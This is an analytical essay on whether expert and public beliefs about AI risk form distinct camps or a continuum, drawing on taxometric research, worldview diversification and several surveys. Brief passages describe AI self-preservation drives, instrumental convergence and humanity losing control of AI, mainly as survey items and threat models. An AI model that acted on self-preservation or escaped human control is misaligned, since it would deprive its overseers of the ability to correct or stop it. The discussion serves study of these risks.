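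Most of this research concerns mental disorders and personality, and none of it concerns beliefs about AI. The closest comparison is a group of traits that includes religious fundamentalism, racist attitudes and interest in science, for which Haslam and colleagues found strong evidence of continuous variation. Fundamentalism is a useful case because it resembles a worldview, in that its beliefs support one another and outsiders readily treat its followers as a distinct kind of person. But beliefs about AI may depend more on a few technical premises than these attitudes do, so the results are only a reason for initial doubt that people fall into distinct camps.

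Even the modern method can wrongly find categories if researchers recruit people from the two extremes. Haslam and colleagues considered autism one of the six conditions most plausibly a real category. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) found that all the studies of autism as a disorder had, at least in part, combined people recruited in different ways, typically people with and without a diagnosis. Across the whole review, which also covered attention-deficit and language disorders, 65% of the analyses with evident or suspected mixing of this kind favored categories, compared with 15% of the others.

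Toffalini and colleagues then tested the effect with simulated people who differed only by degree. Each person had a position on one normally distributed scale and three measurements that reflected it, and anyone in the top 1% received a diagnosis. The sample combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 who had a diagnosis. Across 1,000 repetitions, the median taxometric index was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, which is strong support for categories that did not exist. Mixture modeling also consistently yielded two groups rather than one. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, mixture modeling consistently yielded one group. The taxometric index was often inconclusive, with a median of 0.47, so the taxometric method did not reliably detect the scale even in that sample.

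Discussions of AI risk often select people with opposing views. Debate organizers look for one speaker who expects catastrophe and one who dismisses it, and a survey might recruit half its participants from a forum about AI risk and half from a group of skeptics. Either selection could make people appear to fall into two clear camps even if views in the wider population vary continuously.

### Camps in the AI debate

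*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts well-known people into four positions:

- Tractable: external control is enough.
- Serious: the problem is solvable with effort.
- Severe: external control is inadequate.
- Near-certain: alignment is unsolvable.

The chart groups people by their reasoning rather than their estimates alone, shows a range where someone gave one, and includes a warning that the estimates use different definitions of "doom" and different time horizons. This is more careful than dividing people at a cutoff such as 20%. The labels still combine two questions, whether people can control AI from outside and whether they can align it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can control AI without aligning it. Someone who agreed with them about control but thought alignment was impossible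 would fit both the most optimistic label and the most pessimistic one.

A single label also conceals uncertainty. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, varied with his mood and later rose. Such changes are easy to show on a continuous scale, but a label suggests a settled opinion and makes revising an estimate look like changing sides.

Some campaigners go further and ask people to pick one of two camps. One such call divides the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. It uses a 2025 statement on superintelligence as the test, because the heads of the leading American AI companies declined to sign it. But several of those executives had signed a 2023 statement about extinction risk alongside people now assigned to the opposite camp, so the dividing line depends on which statement is used. A signature is also an imperfect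 measure of belief, since one employee of a leading company reportedly agreed with the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences of signing it.

An informal poll of 39 people in one online community offered more options. Of the respondents, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred, 31% wanted some other regulation, 5% were neutral, and 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. The poll is tiny and is weak evidence about people with money or influence, but it shows differences that a choice between two camps would hide. About half of the respondents wanted either a conditional pause or other regulation, and it is unclear which camp either group belongs in. The pollster was answering someone who had put most of the movement's power and money in the racing camp and no longer identified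 with the movement as a result.

If positions on a scale are normally distributed, splitting people into two camps at the median and replacing each person's position with their camp's average keeps 64% (2/π) of the variance. The other 36% is variation within the camps. The split separates people at the 49th and 51st percentiles, who are only 0.05 standard deviations apart, and groups people at the 51st percentile with those at the 99th, who are 2.3 standard deviations away.

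People in the middle can also hold distinctive opinions. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* rejects the choice between doom and utopia. It predicts that AI could be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else, and that people will be able to trade with AI systems. It also argues that the welfare of those systems deserves much more attention. A chart that placed its author halfway along a line would leave out these opinions, which is a problem for the one-factor model as well as for camps.

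### When a coarse grouping is good enough

Defenders of groups can accept most of this and still use them. Criminologists and psychologists often sort people into a few typical paths, such as children whose behavior problems are "chronic" or "low-stable". Daniel Nagin and Richard Tremblay, who promoted the method, wrote that the existence of distinct groups is "unlikely to be strictly correct" and that they intended the groups as an approximation. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) compares the groups to the bars of a histogram. Each group's average gives the bar's position, and its share of people gives the height. A sum over a few points then replaces an integral over the whole scale.

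This can work well. In the three-step example, a forecaster could replace the normal curve for θ with three worldviews, at θ values of −0.49, 0.2 and 0.89 and with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. These imply risks of 0.04%, 3.1% and 41.2%, and the weighted average is 9.0%, only 0.2 percentage points above the 8.8% from the full curve. The three worldviews don't have to correspond to real camps, and they are much easier to describe and discuss than a curve.

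The approximation gets worse when people differ in more than one way. Sterba and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which a handful of groups recovered the mean and variance of a single scale to within 5%, and those of two scales to within 11%. They found in their own simulations that accuracy can suffer with more scales or smaller samples. Each added scale multiplies the number of groups needed to cover the combinations. If timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty varied separately, three positions on each would make 27 worldviews. The groups also become more misleading. On a single scale they are plainly higher and lower versions of one another, but with three scales they can look like different kinds of people even though they differ only in degree.

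A grouping should therefore predict answers that weren't used to create it. An analyst could sort people by their answers to some questions, then check whether a person's group predicts their other answers as well as their position on a continuous scale does. If so, the grouping is worth using because it is simpler.

Disagreement may also be a mix of clusters and continuous variation. Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues argue in *Kinds versus continua* (2016) that categories and scales are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities, and that the same trait might be continuous for some people and categorical for others. For example, someone who accepts Byrnes's premise about a simple core of intelligence might change several beliefs at once, while someone with no opinion on it might gradually become more worried with each new AI system.

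Disagreement between people can be continuous even if each person's beliefs are a mixture of worldviews. Suppose everyone agrees on the two worldviews in the three-step example and disagrees only about the weight *w* of the pessimistic one. Their average probabilities for the steps are then 0.5 + 0.4*w*, 0.2 + 0.6*w* and 0.1 + 0.6*w*, which is a one-factor model with *w* as the scale. If the weights were spread smoothly between 0 and 1, a survey would find no clusters. Each person would still be right to calculate the risk under each worldview separately and then take the weighted average, which is 25.7% for someone with a weight of 0.5.

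## Fourth view: keep worldviews apart and combine their advice

Someone deciding what to do about AI may not need a single risk estimate. In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed working out a complete plan under each worldview and then combining the plans, for example by giving each a share of the budget. Ngo calls this the policy approach. The alternative, the epistemic approach, is to average the probabilities from different worldviews and act on the result.

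Ngo counts ideologies, moral theories and the outlooks of trusted friends as worldviews, as well as sets of beliefs about AI. Ideally, he would merge them all into one coherent picture, but he recommends the policy approach to people who lack the time, information or ability to do that.

### Problems with blending

Ngo mainly objects that blending merges worldviews before anyone has used them to compare plans. His example is an application to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On one worldview, you will probably get in but regret going. On the other, you will probably not get in but would be happy there. If each of these predictions is 90% likely, the chance that you get in and are glad you went is 9% (0.9 × 0.1) on either worldview. Averaging the worldviews first gives a 50% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of being happy there, which multiply to 25%, much higher than on either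 worldview.

This is the same mistake as multiplying the averages in the three-step example, and a mixture avoids it. Ngo acknowledges that people could average only the final results, but thinks that most people who blend worldviews average the separate answers. He also doubts that the final results can be averaged when worldviews involve different values. Multiplying all of one person's values by 1,000 doesn't change that person's choices, but it gives their values far more weight than everyone else's in a sum.

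The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described a similar problem in 2018, in which the same probabilities give different answers depending on the unit of value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that improving a chicken's life is worth 1% as much as improving a human's, and a 50% chance that it is worth nothing. On average, a chicken is then worth 0.5% of a human. But if the unit is a chicken's life, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and chickens hardly count.

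One proposed remedy is to rescale each worldview's scores to the same mean and variance. Ngo objects that the result depends on how people list the options. If a worldview scores nine options at 0 and a tenth at 1, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the best option is 3.3 standard deviations above the rest. Listing ten minor variations of that option separately raises the standard deviation to 0.5 and cuts the gap to 2, so the worldview loses 40% of its influence.

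These problems are less serious for AI risk than for philanthropy in general. People who disagree about the risk mostly agree that a catastrophe would be terrible, so they can compare plans by how much each lowers its probability. But even people with the same values may struggle to compare, say, technical research with efforts to change a culture. A worldview with extreme stakes can also dominate the average. Ngo mentions Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a promised reward is so large that it outweighs everything else despite being very unlikely.

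His other objections are to setting the weights by accuracy. Someone who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but may miss the one or two that matter most. A set of principles can also be good to live by without predicting much. Averaging also leaves little room for a person's own judgment. If 999 other people seem as reliable as you are, your opinion gets 0.1% of the weight, and you should almost never act on it.

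### A parliament of worldviews

Ngo suggests imagining a parliament in which each worldview has one delegate, with votes in proportion to the worldview's weight. The delegates divide their votes among possible policies, and a policy's chance of winning is proportional to the votes it gets. This lets a minority win on the questions it cares about most. Suppose a pessimistic delegate has 20 votes and uses them all to support preparations for halting AI development. An optimistic delegate has 80 votes and uses 70 to support faster approval of medical AI and 10 to oppose the preparations. The pessimist cast 20 of the 30 votes on the preparations, and so has a two-thirds chance of winning on them.

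One of the four objections Ngo answers is that people can't average turning left and turning right the way they can average two probabilities. He replies that real decisions usually offer many options, so a compromise is likely. A budget, for example, can be divided among the worldviews, with each share spent on what matters most according to that worldview. Another objection is that advice is harder to evaluate than predictions, because people try out only a little of the advice they get. Ngo accepts that people will mostly have to judge worldviews by their predictions, but he would give more credit for being novel and roughly right than for being precisely calibrated.

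A worldview may also deserve more influence over some people or in some circumstances than in others. To handle this, Ngo imagines the delegates bargaining before they know which world they will end up in, so that each gives up influence where it expects to need it least. The last objection is that this has become far too complicated, because good negotiators must understand one another's positions, and people using this approach find that difficult. Ngo replies that people find negotiation intuitive and that simple deals over a few decisions would still be useful.

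### A budget under two worldviews

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on reducing AI risk and gives the pessimistic worldview a weight of 0.2 and the optimistic one 0.8. It can prepare an international agreement to halt AI training or develop safety standards for companies. Each $10 million lowers the risk by the following number of percentage points:

| Program | Pessimistic (weight 0.2) | Optimistic (weight 0.8) | Weighted average |
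|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to halt training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Safety standards | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

According to the blended estimate, the agreement is 2.5 times as effective as the standards, so it should get the whole $100 million. The foundation would then spend everything on a program it thinks is 80% likely to be useless. Splitting the budget by weight would give the agreement $20 million and the standards $80 million.

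The blended plan lowers the average risk by 1 percentage point, while the split lowers it by only 0.52 points, so a foundation that trusts its numbers gives up almost half the benefit by splitting. In return, its plan depends less on the exact weights. Under the blended plan, the foundation would move all its money to the standards if the pessimistic weight fell below about 9%, whereas under the split it would move $1 million for each percentage point the weight changed.

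This comparison assumes that the last $10 million does as much good as the first. Open Philanthropy guessed in 2016 that in areas such as AI risk, spending ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. If the table gives the effect of the first $10 million and each program has returns like these, the best blended plan spends about $79 million on the agreement and $21 million on the standards, almost the reverse of the split by weight. A foundation can therefore have good reason to diversify without keeping worldviews apart. The two methods still recommend different amounts because the split depends only on the weights, while the blended estimate also depends on how much good each program could do.

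### Separate budgets at Coefficient Giving

In *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023), Ngo gives Coefficient Giving's "worldview diversification" as a central example of his approach. In 2018 the funder planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to put at least 50% into buckets concerned with the long-term future and about 10% into straightforward charity. Its *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which emphasize global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and the welfare of animals as well as humans. The funder generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula, and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

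Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 are an example. It warned that transformative AI may arrive soon and said it was urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity. It also committed $1 billion to programs recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, mostly in global health.

Open Philanthropy's original case for diversification included an argument from expected value. Suppose that a standard grant does 5 units of good under one of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the other nine, and that giving ten times as much under one worldview only doubles the good done. One standard grant under each worldview then does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting the same money into the best one does 10. Another argument is that people with different values, if they didn't know who would end up rich, would agree that a rich person should fund everyone's causes to some extent.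 Only the expected-value argument requires a common unit of good.

The example has limited relevance to disputes about AI risk. Concern about catastrophic risks from AI falls mainly under one of the four worldviews, and Ngo says the funder can directly compare the expected value of projects within a worldview. Separate budgets protect global health from competition with AI safety, but they do not divide the AI safety money between people who think alignment is easy and people who think it is hard.

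Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can also waste opportunities. Suppose that an extra $1 million would buy 4 units of progress on the agreement to halt training or 1 unit on safety standards this year, and that next year the numbers will be reversed. Compared with keeping both budgets fixed, moving $1 million from the standards to the agreement this year and $1 million the other way next year would gain each program 3 units without any extra spending.

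Sempere suggests letting worldviews trade funding, but would rather estimate the relative value of different causes and fund them accordingly. The terms of a trade could depend on arbitrary things such as negotiating skill. But Sempere admits that current methods for estimating relative values are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

In this example, saving and borrowing would work as well as trading. The standards program could postpone $1 million of spending until next year while the agreement program spent $1 million early. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan let each bucket save money for later. It also favored giving up a modest, ordinary amount of good under one worldview for a huge, unusual amount under another. Sempere finds these rules inelegant, but they could recover some of the missed gains without an exact exchange rate.

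### Planning for easy and hard alignment

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closer to the disagreement about AI risk. The AI company treats alignment difficulty as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, divides it into three kinds of scenario, and describes its own role in each:

- **Optimistic:** Existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic would help spread the benefits of AI and might turn to problems such as shifts in international power.
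- **Intermediate:** Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful AI.
- **Pessimistic:** Alignment is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would collect evidence of this and try to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI.

Some work is useful in all three scenarios. Better safety tests could show that a system is safe in an optimistic scenario, confirm that the remaining risk is low in an intermediate one, and provide evidence for a warning in a pessimistic one. Anthropic considers finding out which scenario it is in one of its top priorities.

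One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that staff opinion averaged out to a roughly uniform distribution over the possible scenarios. But Anthropic's research leaned toward the more optimistic ones, where it might raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%. So Anthropic makes separate plans but chooses between them partly by expected benefit rather than by probability alone, as someone using a blended estimate would.

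A critic in the same discussion objected that the plans conflict. Rapidly building larger models may be fine if alignment is easy but very dangerous if alignment is nearly impossible, and if Anthropic builds them, it does so whichever scenario is true. The critic also suspected that having several scenarios made it too easy to justify building larger models, because Anthropic could answer any objection by appealing to a different scenario. Even in the pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic planned to study frontier models so that it could raise the alarm.

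This is a hard case for Ngo's claim that a compromise is usually available. Anthropic did propose one, a public commitment to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards. Anthropic could then continue if alignment is easy and stop if it is hard, provided that the tests can distinguish these cases. But Anthropic itself warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

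### Whether to open the worldviews up

A commenter on Ngo's 2022 proposal called the policy approach "totally the wrong direction" and complained that it treats each worldview as a black box. The commenter argued that most worldviews are local, meaning that they consist of a few constraints on how the world works and imply little about everything else, so people can usually combine them without a conflict. When worldviews do conflict, as on alignment, the conflicting constraints may both have held in many other situations. On the commenter's account, one of them must fail to generalize to alignment, and people should look inside the worldviews to find out which one and why.

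Ngo answered that broad worldviews conflict even on subjects they barely cover. A neoliberal may know few details about the environment, and an environmentalist few about the economy, but each is confident that the details will support their own outlook. On AI, Yudkowsky says that no settings of certain variables would solve the alignment problem, while Christiano thinks some would. Combining both claims into one worldview soon leads to a contradiction, but the policies that follow from them might be almost entirely consistent.

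*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* give very different forecasts, but their teams agreed on some policies in a joint essay, which supports Ngo on this point.

The commenter replied that until someone finds the flaw, the most accurate position is that one of the constraints is wrong and nobody knows which. Ngo agreed, but said that people sometimes have to act before they know, and that he recommends looking for a policy consistent with both constraints. By the end, the commenter thought they might not disagree. Researchers with years to study alignment should probably follow the commenter's advice, but Ngo's is more useful to a legislator who has to vote next month.

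### What a weight would mean

In *Frames in context* (2023), Ngo went further and argued that people can't assign a probability distribution to worldviews at all. The argument is about "frames", a broad category that includes ideologies, scientific theories and rules of thumb. The hypotheses in a probability distribution are mutually exclusive, but frames can overlap and be partly true. For example, an economist may be better at predicting the effects of climate policies, while an environmentalist is right about a few big questions and considers most of the economist's forecasts irrelevant, so it is sensible to learn from both.

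The same could be true of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor might be right about how slowly hospitals will adopt it, and *AI 2027* might be right about how quickly it will speed up AI research. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two worldviews would not describe that possibility. One commenter suggested treating this as uncertainty about where each model applies. A forecaster could give a probability to "adoption is slow in hospitals but fast in AI research", which is either true or false. The forecaster could then use ordinary probabilities, but would have to consider the many hybrid worldviews that a simple mixture leaves out.

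In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo argues for degrees of truth between true and false, and for reasoning with whole models instead of separate propositions. He later conceded that most formal accounts of degrees of truth "seem pretty useless" and said that reasoning with models was his main point. His tentative alternative to probabilities resembles a market in which frames gain influence by making good predictions and decisions.

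Even if worldviews are only partly true, many of the events they concern are fairly definite. Apart from borderline cases, humanity either loses control of AI by 2070 or it doesn't, and a forecaster can assign a probability to that. Some people also need that probability. Growiec and Prettner, for example, could not calculate how much consumption a society should sacrifice to remove the risk if they had only a set of separate plans.

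The policy approach also needs weights, to set how many votes each delegate gets. Ngo would base them on how useful each worldview's advice has been. But nobody can yet check most advice about preventing an AI catastrophe, so people would have to rely on predictions about less important events, as they would with a mixture. Ngo also suggests that the weights should reflect what the delegates would have agreed on before knowing which world they were in, but he calls the details an open problem. Two foundations could therefore adopt his approach and still disagree about whether the pessimistic plan should get $5 million or $50 million.

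## Whether surveyed beliefs about AI risk fall into groups

The main evidence that experts hold two distinct worldviews about AI risk is a 2025 survey by Field, who emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

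To choose the questions, Field transcribed 42 interviews with AI experts and used the language model Claude to pick out the experts' objections to concerns about AI safety. Field turned the top nine objections into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then calculated the correlation between the ratings for each pair of statements and drew a diagram linking pairs with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25.

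Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Five of the nine statements define the clusters:

| Statement | Cluster | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
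| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who wanted AGI sooner also tended to agree with the tool statements. Field asked when people should build AGI, so the survey has no data on timelines in the usual sense of when respondents expect AGI to arrive.

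### Clusters of statements, not people

Field grouped related statements, not respondents, so the survey can't show how far apart groups of respondents would be or how many people would fall between them.

Many respondents agreed with statements from both clusters. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least 20% thought both. One respondent complained that people expect a catastrophe to come from rogue AI instead of from slowly accumulating harms, such as fake news and inequality. Someone with that opinion could see AI as a tool and still be very worried.

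The comparison between professions comes closest to measuring how separate the clusters are. Safety researchers scored 1.7 points lower than academics on whether people overstate the risks, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. The gaps were half a standard deviation or less on the two statements closest to the clusters' names, which were about whether AIs will have their own goals and whether they will try to preserve themselves. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

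Field's method would also have found two clusters in a population with no groups. Suppose every answer depends on one continuous scale of worry, which explains 36% of the variation in each answer. Each answer then has a correlation of 0.6 with the scale, and two statements that express the same attitude have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a sample of 111, about 90% of such pairs would exceed Field's threshold. The tool statements would form one cluster and the agent statements another because they express opposite attitudes. If Field had asked people whether self-preservation drives will *not* emerge and whether researchers should *not* be concerned, all five statements would have formed a single cluster.

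Recruiting from a safety fellowship probably strengthened some of the correlations. If safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, their unusual averages alone would create a correlation of about 0.14 between "people overstate the risks" and "we can always turn it off", according to the covariance formula for mixtures. That is more than half the 0.25 needed for a link. For "tools without their own goals" and "people overstate the risks", the figure is only about 0.06, so recruitment doesn't explain the whole pattern.

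### Familiarity with safety research

Field found that the least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety research. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

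Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and worry could lead people to read about safety rather than the reverse.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Field takes this as support for the idea that worldviews are robust. But only 87 people completed this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short passage is also a weak test of how years of familiarity might change opinions.

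### One long tail or two peaks

The largest set of risk estimates comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 2,778 responses from people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those contacted. Of the respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their answers had a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

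A single group whose answers have one peak and a long tail could produce these figures. The normal curve in log-odds from the discussion of the continuous view, with a median of 5% and a variance of 5.9, has this shape and was chosen to match the survey's median and mean. It predicts that the middle half of the answers will span 20 percentage points, compared with 19 in the survey, and that the middle 90% will run from 0.1% to 74%, compared with 0% to 70%.

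The same figures don't rule out two groups. If a fifth of the researchers had an average estimate of 60% and the rest had an average of 5%, the mean would also be about 16%. A histogram of the individual answers, which are available online, may not settle the question because people tend to give round numbers. Suppose that researchers' real opinions follow the single-peaked curve, that everyone whose opinion is between 35% and 65% answers 50%, and that everyone else rounds to the nearest 10%. About 5% of people would then answer 30%, 10% would answer 50% and 2% would answer 70%. The histogram would have a second peak at 50% that isn't in the real opinions. Rounding can also create peaks at 5% and 10%.

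Answers of zero cannot be plotted on a log-odds scale. People who give them may mean one in 300 or one in a billion. Kauk's graph, which uses a logarithmic scale, puts every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis. Replacing each zero with 0.1% would put these people close to others with low estimates. Replacing it with one in a million would put them about seven units lower in log-odds and make them look like a separate camp of skeptics.

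The wording of a question can affect people's answers as much as their worldviews do. Grace and colleagues asked a different random set of researchers for the probability that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the question about AI causing the same outcome in any way, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

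The choice of respondents and answer format can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question by choosing a range. The median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and answered more than two years after the researchers. Combining the two samples would produce two peaks that mainly reflect who took part and how they answered.

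Grace and colleagues also object to sorting people into optimists and pessimists. When they asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. This is evidence against two camps that each rule out the outcome the other expects, but it also means that a single scale of worry leaves out part of what people believe.

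A single distribution with a long tail is therefore the simpler interpretation of the researchers' answers, though a small group of very worried people could be hidden in the tail.

### Why language models agree

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that among the researchers' answers. Answers from models released since March 2026 varied less than those from older models. The typical answer rose with a model's price, from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest.

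This agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' alignment training.

An average like that hides how people disagree. Researchers have used language models in place of human survey respondents, but on this question doing so would remove most of the disagreement that a modeler wants to study. The models' agreement therefore doesn't help to decide whether people's beliefs fall into groups or along a continuous scale.

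### Timelines, takeoff and alignment from the same people

To test whether beliefs about timelines, takeoff and alignment fall into groups, researchers need answers about all three from the same people. Grace and colleagues asked about all three, but gave most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. About 300 people answered each question about takeoff. If the subsets were independent, only about 140 of those 300 also answered the main extinction question, and about 90 of those 140 also estimated when AI will outperform humans at every task. That might be enough to detect a moderate correlation, but not to tell whether people fall into distinct groups or vary along a continuous scale.

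Answers to the separate questions are less extreme than either worldview would suggest. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of such AI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Fifty-seven percent of those asked thought the alignment problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but most did not consider it more valuable to work on.

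A smaller survey does compare two of the answers. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders estimated when AGI would arrive and how likely humanity was to die out or permanently lose power by 2100. The correlation was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher estimates of the risk. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero. The attendees were also unusually similar, with half of their median dates for AGI between 2031 and 2036, which would weaken any correlation.

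The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better source because its members are surveyed repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The four kinds of experts gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Profession therefore divides this panel much less than it divided Field's respondents, but the panel has no separate category for safety researchers, who were Field's outliers.

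Murphy and colleagues asked the experts for ranges as well as single numbers, which let them compare disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation and individual uncertainty for 49%. If all the disagreement came from two equally large camps whose members agreed perfectly among themselves, the camps' forecasts would be 2.04 standard deviations apart, where one standard deviation is a typical member's uncertainty. Two equal normal curves must be more than 2 standard deviations apart to produce two peaks, so the experts' combined forecast would have only a barely visible dip. Actual camps would contain some disagreement and be closer together, which could remove the dip. A combined forecast with one peak is therefore poor evidence against camps, and researchers should look at each person's central estimate instead.

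The panel has also linked faster AI progress to greater risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

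The link between faster progress and greater danger exists within each person's beliefs and doesn't depend on people falling into camps. An expert who expects slow progress can still think that rapid progress would be more dangerous. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters on the panel argued that rapid progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before 10% of humanity died.

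Beliefs about the speed of progress also can't explain most of the disagreement about risk. Someone who accepted both median estimates would put the risk at 2% if they were certain progress would be slow and 10% if they were certain it would be rapid, but the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers to the extinction question ran from 0% to 70%. Although the two surveys define catastrophe differently, people who differ that much must also disagree about what would happen after rapid progress, including whether alignment would succeed.

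### Earlier timelines without higher risk estimates

Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. The median on Metaculus, for example, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This shift has narrowed the range of dates that many forecasters take seriously, but they still disagree. The leaders at the February 2026 meeting gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate over 90% of jobs, including physical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it does arrive. Their definition covered only non-physical work, which should have made their date earlier than the leaders'.

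Beliefs about timelines, takeoff and risk do not seem to be tightly linked, since a large change in timelines came with little change in the other two. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. The median estimate of the chance of dramatically faster progress within two years of such AI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

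Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a rise of about four percentage points in the mean. But many more people answered the question about long-run effects, and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The surveys covered different people, and other events in 2023 may have made some researchers less worried about alignment. Still, the results fit loosely connected beliefs better than beliefs that all change together.

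The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem of comparing different people by surveying the same 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and again nine months later. They predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is "technology of the century" and 9 is "technology of the millennium". The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. But 74% of participants changed their prediction by no more than one point, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. Few people seem to have switched worldviews, although someone who holds a mixture of worldviews could also make a small change by adjusting the weight they give each one.

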